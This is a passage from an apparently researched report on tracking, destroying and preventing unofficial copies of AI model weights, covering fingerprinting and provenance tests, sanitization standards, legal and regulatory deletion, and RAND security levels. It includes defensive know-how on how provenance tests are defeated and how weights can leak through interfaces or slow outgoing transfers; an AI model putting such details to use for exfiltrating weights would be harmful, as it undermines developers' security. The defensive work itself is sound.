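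Hashing each weight array separately makes it possible to recognize a copy even after someone renames the arrays, regroups them into other files or moves them to another format. The program reads the header to locate every array and hashes only its numbers, so the hashes still match as long as the numbers and their order stay the same. This also identifies partial copies. If a folder contains 300 of a model's 1,000 arrays, the program can list which 300, and the security team can look for the rest.

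Array hashes can fail to match even when the model's behaviour is unchanged. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026), which describes a tool for tracing the origins of models, notes that the usual conversion to GGUF reorders the rows of some arrays in Llama-type models. A sweep program has to undo such changes before hashing, but it cannot undo compression or fine-tuning, which change the numbers themselves.

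Model signing uses the same kind of hash to show that a model has not been tampered with. The developer lists the hash of every file and signs the list with a secret key, so that anyone who downloads the model can check it. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, released version 1.0 of a tool for this in April 2025. Signing protects the recipient more than the owner, because an unaltered unofficial copy passes the same check as an official one, and whoever makes the copy can leave out the signature, which is a separate file. A developer that already signs its models can reuse the lists of hashes in its register, but signing otherwise does little to help it track copies.

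### Recognising compressed and fine-tuned versions

Compression and ordinary fine-tuning change almost every number in a model, but usually only slightly. A program can therefore compare two models number by number and test whether they are closer than expected by chance.

Bin Adil and Aamir's tool compares models without reading them in full. It takes 32 blocks of 16,384 numbers from each large array, or about half a million numbers per array. It chooses the positions based on the array's role, layer and size, so it samples the same places in any two models of the same shape. One of its measures is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers are proportional and close to 0 when they are unrelated. A 4-bit version of Mistral 7B, a public model, scored 0.998 against its 16-bit original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape. The tool needed only 149 megabytes of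 the 4-bit version's 4.4-gigabyte file. One lightly fine-tuned version of Llama 2 scored 0.9998 against its parent.

The full tool combines four such measures into a probability that two models are related. In a test on public models with documented origins, it identified the right parent for all 13 derived models, and none of the 107 unrelated pairs reached its reporting threshold of 0.9. These samples are small enough that, if the pairs were independent, the false-alarm rate could be as high as 2.8% and the detection rate as low as 79%, at the 95% confidence level. An AI company might have 5,000 files from public models on its disks, and a 2.8% false-alarm rate would then produce 140 false alarms.

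Bin Adil and Aamir set a high threshold because they consider a false public accusation the worst mistake their tool could make. A company searching its own disks has more reason to worry about missed copies, which may stay where they are for years, than about false alarms, which an engineer can rule out in a few minutes. It would make sense for the company to lower the threshold and inspect more files by hand, even though one unrelated pair in the test scored 0.66.

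The tool could not identify every copy. It returned no decision for a model in GPTQ, another 4-bit format, although it still ranked the true parent first. It found no match for SOLAR, which its developers made by expanding a model from 32 to 48 layers. It also cannot reliably distinguish a heavily compressed copy from a lightly fine-tuned one, but this hardly matters for a sweep because the company needs to find both.

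*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a test of whether two models were trained independently, with a false-alarm rate the user can choose. The test relies on the internal units of a neural network having no natural order. Shuffling them, along with their connections, leaves the model's answers unchanged. If two teams train models separately, the first unit in one model is no more likely to resemble the first unit in the other than any other unit, but fine-tuning a model leaves its units roughly where they were.

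The test pairs each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other, using each unit once. It then checks whether the first unit is paired with the first, the second with the second, and so on. The result is a p-value, the probability of an alignment at least this good between two unrelated models. A company that flags only p-values below one in a million should expect 0.1 false alarms in 100,000 comparisons. This guarantee requires assumptions about how the company trained its own model, but none about the unknown file.

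Zhu and colleagues tried the test on the 210 pairs formed by 21 models of the same design. It found all 69 related pairs, including those with a model made by training Llama 2 on another 750 billion tokens. The p-values for the related pairs were too small for the computer to represent. Mistral's chief executive had said that the leaked Miqu model derives from Llama 2, and the test confirmed this from the weights.

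Deliberately shuffling the units defeats this version of the test, so Zhu and colleagues designed another that runs text through both models and matches their units in two ways. If the models are related, the two matchings agree, however the units have been shuffled. The new test still recognised a model after the researchers replaced any one of its 32 main processing blocks with a larger one trained from scratch. It offers no mathematical guarantee, but its results on the 141 unrelated pairs were distributed much like true p-values.

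Other tests compare what happens inside two models as they process the same text. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared six methods on public models from seven families, counting a pair as related if it scored at least 0.5. The counts below are calculated from the paper's published percentages.

| Test | What it compares | Related pairs missed | Unrelated pairs flagged |
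|---|---|---|---|
| PCS | The weights | 7 of 84 | 0 of 588 |
| ICS | Combinations of weights that survive shuffling | 6 of 98 | 0 of 672 |
| REEF | Internal activity | 0 of 98 | 672 of 672 |
| CREF | Internal activity | 0 of 98 | 658 of 672 |
| AttnDiff | Patterns of attention between words | 0 of 98 | 480 of 672 |
| TrFP | How the activity changes from layer to layer | 0 of 98 | 0 of 672 |

REEF missed no copies, but only because it flagged everything it tested. Models trained separately on similar text develop similar internal activity, so similarity alone is poor evidence of copying. REEF's measure also overstates similarity. With 200 samples, it gave two sets of random numbers a similarity of 0.976, which fell to 0.001 after a statistical correction. AttnDiff's result is partly due to the shared threshold of 0.5. Its related pairs averaged 0.988 and its unrelated pairs 0.751, so a higher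 threshold would probably have helped. A higher threshold would not have fixed REEF's result, because REEF rated one model as more similar to an unrelated model than to its own fine-tuned version.

TrFP made no errors, but Tang and colleagues invented it, and nobody else seems to have repeated the comparison. It also requires the company to run each suspicious file, which takes a lot of computing for a model that fills several processors. The weight comparisons need much less computing and raised no false alarms, but they missed 6% to 8% of the related pairs. In a separate test, PCS found almost no connection between a model and its pruned copy, which had parts removed to make it smaller. The company could therefore compare the weights first and run only the files that still look suspicious, for example because their shapes resemble a cut-down version of a private model.

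Error rates also depend on what the testers count as related. *AWM* (2025) presents another method of comparing weights and reports that it perfectly separated related from unrelated models on 150 pairs, some involving further training on up to 5.5 trillion tokens. In *Who Built This Model?*, Chen, Shang and Liu (2026) tested whether the same method could tell models of different sizes in the same product line from unrelated models, and it did worse than guessing. That failure doesn't matter in a search for copies, because a smaller model that the developer trained separately isn't a copy of the larger one.

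Chen and colleagues' method for this task could help with a file that matches no register entry. It calculates the square root of the sum of the squared values in each array, then compares how this number rises and falls from layer to layer. In their tests on more than 110 pairs of models, it distinguished more clearly than earlier methods between unrelated models, models from the same product line and models with a common base. A sweep program could calculate these numbers while hashing the arrays and show the security team which product line to investigate first.

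If the suspect model runs on somebody else's servers, the company can only send it questions. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that compares the first token two models produce in response to many random prompts. The researchers conclude that one model derives from the other only if the two agree more often than the suspect agrees with any of a set of unrelated models. On more than 600 public models, 90% to 95% of the derivations they reported were real, and they found 80% to 90% of those that existed. The largest of these models had 4 billion parameters, so the figures may not hold for frontier models. At these rates, a positive result is enough to justify an investigation but not an accusation.

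These statistical tests are most useful for finding copies that people made openly and then forgot, and for identifying leaked files that turn up elsewhere. They are a weak defence against an employee who wants to hide a copy, because encrypting the file is easier than disguising the weights and defeats every test that needs to read them.

### Estimating how many copies the search missed

A company can have two teams search for copies independently, then use the overlap between their results to estimate how many copies both missed. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark and release them, then catch more and check what share are marked.

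Suppose the first sweep finds 40 copies and the second finds 30, with 24 in common. The second sweep found 24 of the first sweep's 40, or 60%. If it found 60% of all the copies, the 30 it found must come from a total of 50:

estimated total = 40 × 30 ÷ 24 = 50

Together the sweeps found 40 + 30 − 24 = 46 different copies, which leaves an estimated four that neither found. The estimate is quite uncertain because the counts are small, and a rough 95% range for the total runs from the 46 already found to about 55.

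The formula assumes that the two sweeps find copies independently. In practice, both tend to find the same easy copies, such as a folder on a research server, and miss the same hard ones, such as a renamed archive on a laptop that is seldom switched on. This overlap makes the search look more complete than it is.

An invented example shows how large the error can be. Suppose there are 70 copies, of which 30 are easy to find and 40 are hard to find, and each sweep finds 90% of the easy copies and 10% of the hard ones. Each sweep finds about 31 copies, and about 25 copies turn up in both. The formula gives a total of about 39, so the company believes it has missed one or two copies when it has missed about 33.

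The estimate leaves out any copies that neither sweep can reach. If another 20 were on employees' own drives, the sweeps would still find 40 and 30 copies with 24 in common, and the estimate would still be 50 rather than 70.

The estimate can also be too high. If one team concentrates on servers and the other on laptops, they will find few of the same copies, however thorough they are. With an overlap of only six, the same sweeps would suggest a total of 200. Both teams should therefore cover the same devices by different methods. One might trace copies from the logs, while the other examines the disks without using the logs. They should work at about the same time, since copies made or deleted between the sweeps would distort the overlap, and they should not share their findings until both have finished.

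### The Microsoft exposure of 2023

Microsoft's accidental exposure of 38 terabytes, mentioned earlier, shows how a search that relies on inventories can miss copies. Researchers in the company's AI division had published a link on GitHub for downloading some open-source models. The access token in the link, a string of characters that works for anyone who has it, opened the whole storage account instead of just those models. The account included backups of two employees' workstations. The security company Wiz discovered the exposure and reported it to Microsoft in June 2023.

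If one of those workstations had contained a weight file, the backup would have contained a copy of it. A sweep of the employees' computers would have found the original but not the copy. An inventory of the storage account would have listed the backups, perhaps under names that gave no hint of their contents, but would not have shown that strangers could download them. An administrator could not have looked up the token in a list either, because users can generate this type of token on their own computers from the account's key, and Microsoft's cloud service keeps no record of them.

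A register would have helped only if someone had entered the backups in it, and even then it would have listed the research team as having access, when anybody with the link could get in. To find a copy like this, the security team has to look inside the disk images in its storage accounts. It also has to test from outside the company what its published links open, because the account's settings may not show this.

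## Deciding which copies to keep and destroying the rest

Once a developer has a list of its copies, it has to decide whether to keep each one where it is, move it to central storage (a few closely guarded servers for official copies) or destroy it.

### A rule for each copy

The security team can take each copy through four questions, stopping as soon as an answer settles the matter.

1. Does a legal hold cover it? A legal hold is a duty to preserve material that may be evidence. If one applies, move the copy to sealed storage until the lawyers release it.
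2. Does a named owner have a current use for it? If not, destroy it.
3. Could another official copy serve the same use? If so, destroy this one.
4. Does its location meet the security standard for that model? If so, keep it and set an expiry date. If not, move it.

Most disagreements will be about what counts as a use. Asking which job will read the file, and when, is a better test than asking whether it might be useful one day, which is true of any checkpoint. The owner shouldn't make the final decision, because the owner benefits from the convenience of a copy while the whole company bears the risk of a leak.

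The company seldom needs to keep copies that its engineers can easily remake. Compressing a model takes far less computing than training it, so the company can delete a 4-bit version after use and keep the script and settings that produced it. But it would have to repeat part of the training run to recover a deleted training checkpoint.

Owners might get two weeks to claim a copy, during which nobody can open the files. If the copy is on a laptop, the team should first move it to central storage, since a laptop is a poor place to keep it. If nobody claims the copy, the team should check whether it is the last one of a released model. If so, they should offer it to whoever runs the archive before deleting anything, because preservation can also be a reason to keep a copy.

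To move a copy, the engineer encrypts the transfer, recalculates the fingerprint at the new location, checks that the model loads, and only then destroys the original. If the engineer deletes the original first and the new file turns out to be corrupted, the model may be lost. If the original is never deleted, there are now two copies.

The table applies the rule to ten copies of two invented models: Heron 2, which is in service, and its retired predecessor, Heron 1.

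| Copy | Situation | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Heron 2, 16-bit, central storage | Master copy, owned by the archive team | Keep |
| Heron 2, 16-bit, second data centre | Guards against loss of the master; separate administrators | Keep |
| Heron 2 on the serving machines | Answers customers' requests | Keep until the model retires |
| Heron 2, 16-bit, old research server | No owner | Destroy |
| Heron 2 checkpoint, 14 TB, old research server | Safety researchers are studying how the model changed during training | Move the 2 TB of weights, destroy the rest |
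| Heron 2, 4-bit, evaluation storage | Accuracy test in progress; storage meets the standard | Keep until the test ends |
| Heron 2, 4-bit, engineer's laptop | Debugging a script, which the engineer could do remotely on the evaluation copy | Destroy |
| Backup image of that laptop | Contains the 4-bit version; no owner | Destroy |
| Heron 1, 16-bit, old research server | Last unmodified copy of a model the company promised to preserve | Move |
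| Heron 1, fine-tuned, old research server | Evidence in a lawsuit | Move to sealed storage |

Seven copies remain, none of them on the laptop or the old research server. The checkpoint shrinks from 14 terabytes to 2 because the researchers want to run the model but don't plan to resume training. Somebody may need to copy the engineer's other files off the backup image before destroying it. The review also shows that Heron 1 has only one unmodified copy, so the archive team should make a second.

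### How many copies guard against loss

Extra copies protect a model against a failed disk or a mistyped command, but any of them can leak. Suppose, for example, that each copy independently has a 1% chance of being lost and a 0.5% chance of leaking in a year. The chance of losing all n copies is then 0.01ⁿ, and the chance of at least one leak, using the formula given earlier, is 1 − 0.995ⁿ.

| Copies | Chance of losing all of them | Chance that at least one leaks |
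|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.5% |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1.0% |
| 3 | 1 in 1 million | 1.5% |
| 4 | 1 in 100 million | 2.0% |
| 10 | Practically zero | 4.9% |

Going from one copy to three cuts the chance of total loss from 1% to one in a million and triples the chance of a leak. The second copy removes 0.99 percentage points of loss risk and adds about 0.5 points of leak risk, so it is worth having if losing the weights would be at least half as bad as leaking them. The third copy adds almost as much leak risk again but removes only 0.0099 points of loss risk, so it is worth having only if a loss would be about 50 times as bad as a leak. For the fourth copy, a loss would have to be about 5,000 times as bad, because copies beyond the third add leak risk while barely reducing the risk of loss.

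The one-in-a-million figure holds only if the copies are lost independently, which is rarely quite true. Suppose there is also a 0.1% chance that one event, such as an attack on the administrators' account, wipes out every copy. The chance of total loss then stays above 0.1% however many copies the company makes under that account. Putting the second copy under different administrators reduces the risk far more than adding a third under the same ones. Similarly, the many copies on serving machines are a poor backup because one faulty update could overwrite them all.

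Encryption makes an extra copy less risky because a thief needs both the file and its key. If each has an independent 0.5% chance of leaking, the chance that both leak is one in 40,000. A third encrypted copy then reduces the risk of loss by more than it raises the risk of a leak. But if the company loses the key, it loses every copy that the key protects, so it needs to keep two or three well-guarded copies of the key.

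### From ordinary deletion to the furnace

The current US guidance on removing data from storage is *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (SP 800-88 Revision 2). NIST, the national standards agency, published it in September 2025 to replace a 2014 version. It concentrates on how to run a sanitisation programme. For most techniques, it refers readers to IEEE 2883, an engineering standard for erasing storage, to National Security Agency specifications, or to a standard their own organisation has approved.

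The July draft of *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025) grades sanitization methods by the effort needed to recover the data. Clearing prevents recovery with ordinary software. Purging prevents recovery even by a state-of-the-art laboratory and may leave the device reusable. Destroying gives that same protection but makes the device unusable. Frontier weights probably call for at least purging, because the likely thieves include states with such laboratories.

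Deleting a file of weights the ordinary way may not erase them. The operating system usually removes the file's entry from the disk's index and marks the space as free. The weights can stay on the disk until something overwrites them, and until then recovery software may be able to restore the file.

Overwriting replaces the weights with other data. Chandramouli and Hibbard write that this typically hinders recovery even in a laboratory. They advise against the old practice of overwriting a hard drive many times, up to 39 in some schemes, because it achieves very little. Drives that need more protection require a stronger method than overwriting.

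Overwriting is unreliable on solid-state drives, which most laptops use. These drives write new data to different memory cells to spread the wear, so the old data can remain in cells that the computer can no longer reach. Chandramouli and Hibbard give the example of a drive with 1,024 gigabytes of physical storage, of which the user can reach 900. The other 124 gigabytes could hold a quarter of a trillion-parameter model stored at 4 bits per parameter.

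Many drives have built-in erase commands that reach the hidden cells, but users have to trust that the manufacturer implemented them properly. The commands usually work on the whole drive, so it is easier to purge an entire drive than to purge one model and leave everything else. Degaussing, which applies a strong magnetic field, can purge older magnetic drives but is unlikely to remove anything from a solid-state drive.

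Cryptographic erasure destroys the key and leaves the encrypted file in place. Erasing a 256-bit (32-byte) key makes 2 terabytes of weights unreadable, typically in a fraction of a second. Cryptographic erasure is also the only method that works on copies nobody has found, such as a duplicate of the encrypted file made by a backup program.

Cryptographic erasure works only under certain conditions. Encryption must have been on before the weights first reached the drive, because turning it on later can leave readable remnants. The company also has to destroy every copy of the key, including backups and any copy that an outside party holds for safekeeping. If another key protects the first one, destroying that outer key can be enough. Cryptographic erasure does not affect a copy that someone saved in readable form while the model was running.

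Developers can prepare for this from the start. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* asks signatories to encrypt stored parameters with at least 256-bit security, and to decrypt them only into memory that loses its contents when the power goes off. If each copy has its own key, the company can erase copies one at a time. If the 200 checkpoints in the earlier training run example shared a key, the company would have to erase all of them or none. SNIA (2024), a trade association for the storage industry, describes drives that can encrypt each write with a different key. A separate system stores the keys, and the drive loses them when the power goes off.

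A failed drive can't carry out an erase command, so physical destruction is the last resort. Chandramouli and Hibbard list melting, burning and disintegration, but they warn against shredding or pulverising drives unless they hold only the least sensitive data, because modern drives store data so densely. Shooting a hole through a drive can leave parts of it readable. Returning a failed drive to the manufacturer under warranty puts it outside the company's control, so the company should arrange to keep its broken drives.

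The physical methods do not suit cloud storage, where customers have no physical access to the disks and may share them with others. Chandramouli and Hibbard say cryptographic erasure may be the only option there, and they advise organisations to understand this before storing anything sensitive. An IEEE standard for sanitising cloud and virtual storage was still under development when SNIA listed the field's standards.

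### What survives a deletion

Even thorough erasure affects only the storage being erased, and storage systems are largely designed to prevent data loss. For example, in versioned cloud storage, an administrator has to delete each hidden old version separately.

Snapshots are harder to clean because they usually can't be edited. To remove one model, the company has to delete every snapshot that includes it, along with the other data backed up there. Some backups are locked until a set date to keep criminals from destroying them, and even the owner can't delete them before then. A deletion may reach a replica at another site after a delay, or not at all if the replica's operators configured it to ignore deletions. Serving machines may also keep a copy on a local disk to restart quickly.

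These delays can keep a deleted file recoverable for a year. In a hypothetical case, an engineer deletes a weight file on 1 November 2026. The storage system keeps a hidden copy for 30 days, until 1 December. The last snapshot containing the file, taken on 31 October, lasts 90 days, until 29 January 2027. A backup from the same night lasts a year, until 31 October 2027. The entry in the register of copies should stay open until that date, unless someone removes the backup earlier. If an administrator restores the server from the backup, the file returns, so every restoration should end with a new sweep.

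Encrypting each copy under its own key avoids most of this work, because destroying the key makes that copy's versions, snapshots and backups unreadable at once. Where that isn't possible, the company can exclude weight folders from routine backups and rely on the two or three copies it keeps deliberately.

### Evidence that a copy is gone

Chandramouli and Hibbard distinguish between verifying an erasure (checking that the operation finished without errors) and validating it (deciding whether it was effective enough for that data). For example, an engineer can verify that a degausser ran correctly on a solid-state drive even though the weights are still on the drive. Chandramouli and Hibbard consider it unnecessary to read back samples of an erased drive unless the organisation requires it.

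They also recommend a certificate for each device that lists its make, model and serial number, the method and tool used, and the name and signature of whoever checked the result. For weights, the certificate should also include the register entry and the fingerprint, because a serial number identifies the drive but not which AI model's weights it held.

The most useful evidence that a copy is gone depends on how the company destroyed it. For cryptographic erasure, it is a log from the key system showing that every copy of the key was destroyed, and a failed attempt to open the file. For a burned drive, two people can record the serial number before it goes into the furnace. For cloud storage, the company can take a new inventory, including hidden versions, after the last retention period ends. An email saying that someone deleted a copy is not enough, because the sender may be mistaken.

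All of this evidence concerns a particular file or device, so it can't show that nobody made another copy beforehand. The company should therefore keep the file hashes after deleting the weights. The hashes are useless to a thief, and a later sweep can use them to recognise an exact copy that reappears.

Proof of deletion also has a regulatory use, because signatories to the Code of Practice commit to protecting a model until they publish its parameters or securely delete them. The commitment can also lapse for old weights that a company still holds, because the code exempts a model that is less capable than at least one model with public parameters.

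### Reasons not to delete

A legal hold overrides any expiry date. The company's lawyers have to decide which versions it covers and whether one copy is enough, since a security team that deletes supposed duplicates could be destroying evidence. But the hold doesn't require the weights to stay where they were. If the lawyers agree to the move, the company can usually preserve the evidence and restrict access to the weights by keeping an encrypted copy that opens only when a lawyer and a security officer act together. Each hold also needs a review date, or the company will still have the copy after the lawsuit ends.

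Safety tests are another reason to keep weights. The Code of Practice asks for reproducible evaluations, meaning that the same data, code and conditions give consistent results. Its examples of how to show this include sharing the test materials with regulators and having outsiders repeat the work. It doesn't list keeping the weights, but nobody can rerun a test without them. One copy of each version that the company tested for a release decision should be enough. The code also tells signatories to make a version with few or no safeguards available to evaluators. The lack of safeguards makes this version useful for measuring what the model can do, but it also means this would be among the worst copies to leak.

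A developer also needs to keep the previous release for a while in case the new one fails and has to be rolled back. The old copy becomes less necessary once the new model has run reliably, so it can have an expiry date a few months after the switch.

Promises to preserve models last much longer. Anthropic has committed to keeping the weights of all its publicly released models, and of any models it deploys for significant internal use after the announcement, for at least the lifetime of the company. Haggstrom's *On model weight preservation* dates the announcement to 4 November 2025. Anthropic wanted to avoid giving up options irreversibly and to be able to offer past models again. The company called the step small and cheap, which is plausible because a stored model needs a few terabytes of disk, while a model in service occupies expensive processors.

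Anthropic restated the promise in 2026. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* reports that the company retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026, the first model to go through its full retirement process. It gives reasons for caution about retiring models, including the loss to users who value a particular one, limits on research, and possible risks to safety and model welfare.

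A developer can keep such a promise by storing two copies of each model. The promise gives no reason to keep research duplicates, compressed versions or most training checkpoints, but it does extend the period during which a leak can happen. At the invented rate of 0.5% per copy per year, two copies have an 18% chance of at least one leak over 20 years. The expected harm is smaller than that figure suggests, because open models will probably have overtaken the weights long before then. Archived copies can also stay encrypted and offline, since nobody needs them at short notice.

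For at least ten years after a model goes on the market, signatories to the Code of Practice must keep documents describing its architecture, its integration into other systems, its evaluations and its safety measures. They must keep their records of serious incidents for at least five years. Neither requirement covers the weights, so a company can delete a model and still have to keep the documents about it. The company should record in those documents which fingerprint each test applied to, so that readers can later tell which version the results describe.

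### Copies held by partners

A developer has fewer partner copies to manage if it gives partners access to the model on its own servers instead of handing over the weights. It can often do this for outside evaluators, who may need to see a model's internal activity and test the version with the fewest safeguards. The Code of Practice directs signatories to give evaluators this level of access where appropriate, and requires evaluators to have suitable security procedures and agree to protect confidential information.

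If a partner needs the files, the contract should identify the versions by fingerprint and name the machines that may hold them. It should apply the same terms to anything the partner makes from the weights, since a compressed or fine-tuned version can be as sensitive as the original. The leaked Miqu files, for example, were a compressed version. The contract should also set a rule for backups, because partners that follow good practice back up their servers automatically.

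Every copy should have an expiry date based on the work it is needed for. Under the code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, so an evaluator's copy might expire after six weeks unless the developer approves it again. A customer's copy could expire with the service contract, or sooner if the developer replaces the model.

A developer can enforce an expiry date on a partner's copy of the weights if it controls the encryption key. The partner's machines request the key each time they start the model, and when the contract ends the developer stops supplying the key and destroys it. This works well on a cloud company's servers, but it can't work on an isolated network such as the classified one at Los Alamos, where the machines can't contact the developer. In that case the parties have to agree in advance who will destroy the drives and who will witness it. A partner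 determined to cheat could also get around key control by saving the decrypted weights from memory before the contract ends.

At the end, the partner should sign a deletion certificate that covers derived copies, snapshots and backups. It should list anything that remains, why it was kept and when it will be deleted. The developer can rely on the certificate more if the contract lets it inspect the partner's logs and storage.

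### When a regulator orders a model deleted

Regulators can also require a company to delete a model. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) did so in a settlement with Everalbum, the maker of the photo storage app Ever. The FTC alleged that the company had switched on face recognition for most users without letting them turn it off. It also alleged that Everalbum had kept the photos and videos of people who closed their accounts, despite promising to delete them.

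The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* covers any model or algorithm that Everalbum developed "in whole or in part" using biometric information from the app's users, such as images of their faces. The JOLT Digest, published at Harvard Law School, reports that FTC Commissioner Rohit Chopra called the requirement to give up these models an "important course correction". He contrasted it with earlier cases in which Google paid $170 million and Facebook paid $5 billion, but neither had to give up models built from improperly obtained data.

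Within 90 days of the order being issued, Everalbum had to delete the models and confirm the deletion in a written statement sworn under penalty of perjury. It could keep material that a government agency requested or that the law required it to keep, including evidence in a lawsuit, but the statement had to describe that material in detail and name the specific legal obligation. Once the obligation ended, the company had 30 days to delete the material and swear that it had done so. The exception covers only legal duties and government requests, so a developer under a similar order could not keep retired models because it had promised to preserve them.

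The company also had to submit a sworn compliance report after one year, keep records showing that it had complied, and answer written requests from the FTC within ten days. FTC staff could interview employees who agreed to it. The order doesn't require an erasure log or an outside inspection of the deletion. It also doesn't define deletion, so it's unclear whether destroying an encryption key would count. The pressure to comply comes mainly from the personal risk to whoever signs the statement.

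A frontier developer would find such an order much harder to obey. It would have to delete everything trained from the forbidden data, including fine-tuned descendants, compressed versions and copies held by partners. The parent field in the register would show which copies those are. An executive at a company with no register would have to swear that the copies were gone without knowing how many had existed.

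## Preventing new copies on staff devices and servers

A company that destroys its unofficial copies will soon have new ones unless it also makes the files harder to copy and speeds up approved access to them.

### The five security levels

RAND defines each of its five security levels by the attackers that a system at that level can probably stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it and sets stricter rules on copies.

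| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rules on copies |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | The company trusts staff to keep weights on its own devices, networks and cloud accounts |
| SL2 | Professionals making untargeted or moderate attempts | Weights stay on servers, never on laptops; the company blocks copies that break the rules or regularly searches for them |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Weights stay in a few central places; staff can't read the files directly or make another copy on their own |
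| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hacking groups | Weights sit on physically separate systems, and hardware caps how much data can leave |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights stay on a completely isolated network or inside tamper-proof devices that can't output them |

At SL2, a researcher may copy weights to another server without telling anyone, provided the new copy has the same encryption and access controls. The company can rely on sweeps to find copies that lack these protections. At SL3, it has to stop staff from making unofficial copies at all. The threat model for SL2 leaves out insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks at that level. The step from SL2 to SL3 therefore matters most for limiting unofficial copies.

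RAND based the levels largely on interviews with 32 experts (the report's conclusion gives 31). Fourteen worked at frontier AI companies and six were government specialists in information security. The others came from the security industry, independent AI research and the study of insider threats. The researchers revised the levels over several rounds of comments and call them benchmarks, "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime".

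The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, differed over details of SL3, and disagreed more deeply about SL4 and SL5. Some thought SL3 was enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. The levels are based on expert judgement, so a company that meets SL3 knows it has done what many specialists recommend, but not how much it has reduced the chance of a leak.

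### Central storage, separate keys and two-person approval

With central storage, engineers don't need their own copies of the weights, because they can submit jobs to a machine beside the storage and get back the results. RAND's SL3 allows separate copies for training, research and serving customers, as long as a central team manages them. The machines that hold these copies should not be used for anything else, because any other program gives a thief another way in. This rules out ordinary cloud services that put several customers on one machine.

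Encryption protects the stored files if the key is kept separately. When a job starts, the machine running the model proves its identity to a separate key system, receives the key and decrypts the weights into its memory. Neither a storage administrator nor a key administrator can then read the weights on their own. RAND asks for at least 128-bit encryption at SL1, and for 256-bit encryption and a dedicated key management system at SL2. The key system is probably the more important change, because today's computers already can't guess a 128-bit key, and a longer key doesn't help if an engineer pastes it into a script.

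This protection ends once the machine decrypts the weights. Someone with full control of the machine can copy the weights from memory to a disk, so the company also has to limit what people can do on machines that run the model.

Sometimes the company needs another copy, for example to open a new data centre. At SL3, several people have to approve any new copies, including a senior executive such as the head of information security, and each approval covers a fixed number of copies. RAND suggests that no more than 20 people should be able to make them. The program that copies the weights should itself check for the approvals, because a separate form is easy to skip. The company also has to block any other way to reach the same files.

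A thief who controls two employees' laptops could request a copy from one and approve it from the other overnight. To counter a similar attack, RAND's SL4 requires changes to the code that guards the weights to wait at least 24 hours, so that other people have time to notice and object. The same delay would suit copies for a new data centre, which nobody needs within an hour. Approvers also get tired, and someone who receives forty requests a day will stop reading them, so the company should reserve two-person approval for copying the weights and reading them directly.

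### Using the weights without reading them

A hardened interface is software that lets staff use the weights without being able to read or copy the files. Customers already use closed models this way, and many employees need little more access than that. An evaluator, for example, can send a model 10,000 questions and score the answers without opening the weight file.

Fine-tuning is harder because it changes the weights. A program has to work backwards from the model's errors, layer by layer, to find how each weight should change. RAND suggests dividing this work between the researcher's program and the server that holds the weights:

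1. The researcher's program sends an example to the server, as lists of numbers that represent its tokens. The server runs it through the model and returns the results from the final layer.
2. The program compares these results with the desired answer and calculates how each should change to reduce the error. These values are called gradients.
3. The program sends the gradients to the server, which works backwards through the layers and returns the gradients for the original inputs.

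During the last step, the server can also update the weights, save the new version in central storage, and immediately enter it in the register of copies. The researcher chooses the examples and decides what counts as a good answer, but never receives the weights.

An interface can leak the weights even if it has no copy command. RAND gives the example of a function that returns the weight at a position the user specifies. This would be useful for debugging, but a program that called it a million times a second could collect a trillion-parameter model in under twelve days. A function that lets users write their own formula for the model's error is also dangerous, because an engineer could write one that returns the value of a single weight, then do the same for the next. Reviewers therefore have to consider what someone could learn from millions of calls to a function, as well as from one.

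Some research needs more freedom than a fixed set of functions allows. For such research, RAND suggests letting approved researchers run any code on the server while limiting how much data comes out. One of its examples is a limit of 400 kilobytes an hour, or about 890 bits per second. RAND estimates that a person can read only about 100 bits per second, so a researcher looking at tables and error messages would seldom notice the limit. Extracting a half-terabyte model at that rate would take more than 140 years.

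The remaining option is an isolated room. Engineers there can run any code and see unlimited output, but the computers have no outside connections and nobody may carry storage devices in or out. This suits debugging when engineers don't know in advance what to look for. It costs more and is difficult to provide for hundreds of people. It also depends on guards finding storage devices, which keep getting smaller.

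RAND's SL3 limits the output-capped interface to 100 people and the isolated room to 50. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a large cut was unnecessary or impractical. Hardened interfaces make this disagreement less important, because someone who can only query a model poses much less risk than someone who can read its files.

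### Stopping transfers to unmanaged devices

Some people will still have direct access, and interfaces can have faults, so the company also needs to stop weights from reaching devices it doesn't manage. Under RAND's SL3, the company disables USB ports for unapproved devices and keeps computers and phones that don't meet the security policy off its network. RAND recommends enforcing rules through software wherever possible. A personal drive then won't work even if an engineer forgets the policy and plugs it in.

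Monitoring software can look for transfers that these blocks miss. It can use the same file-header check as the sweeps, and file size can reveal weights even when they are encrypted. To catch somebody who sends a model in small pieces, the software has to add up each user's transfers over days or weeks. RAND recommends adding up activity this way to spot suspicious queries to a model, and the same reasoning applies to files.

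The destination of a transfer is a better guide to unofficial copying than its size, since AI researchers routinely move large datasets and alerts based on size alone would set off many false alarms. A transfer of 500 gigabytes between two approved research servers is normal, but the same transfer to a laptop is a good reason to call the laptop's owner.

An alert is useful only if somebody can act on it in time. Copying to a local drive can finish before an analyst reads the alert, so the software should block such transfers automatically. An upload over a home connection is slow enough that an analyst can ask the person about it before deciding whether to block it.

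### Limits on outgoing data

Because weights are so large, a limit on outgoing data can slow a theft without disturbing most work. If a company lets only 20 gigabytes a day leave the servers that hold its weights, stealing a 2-terabyte model would take 100 days.

A thief could cut this time to 25 days by compressing the model to 4 bits per number before sending it. RAND advises companies to assume that the useful part is at most a tenth of the model's size in memory. Many large models consist of sub-networks, and a thief might gain dangerous abilities from only some of them. At 20 gigabytes a day, a tenth of the model would take ten days to send.

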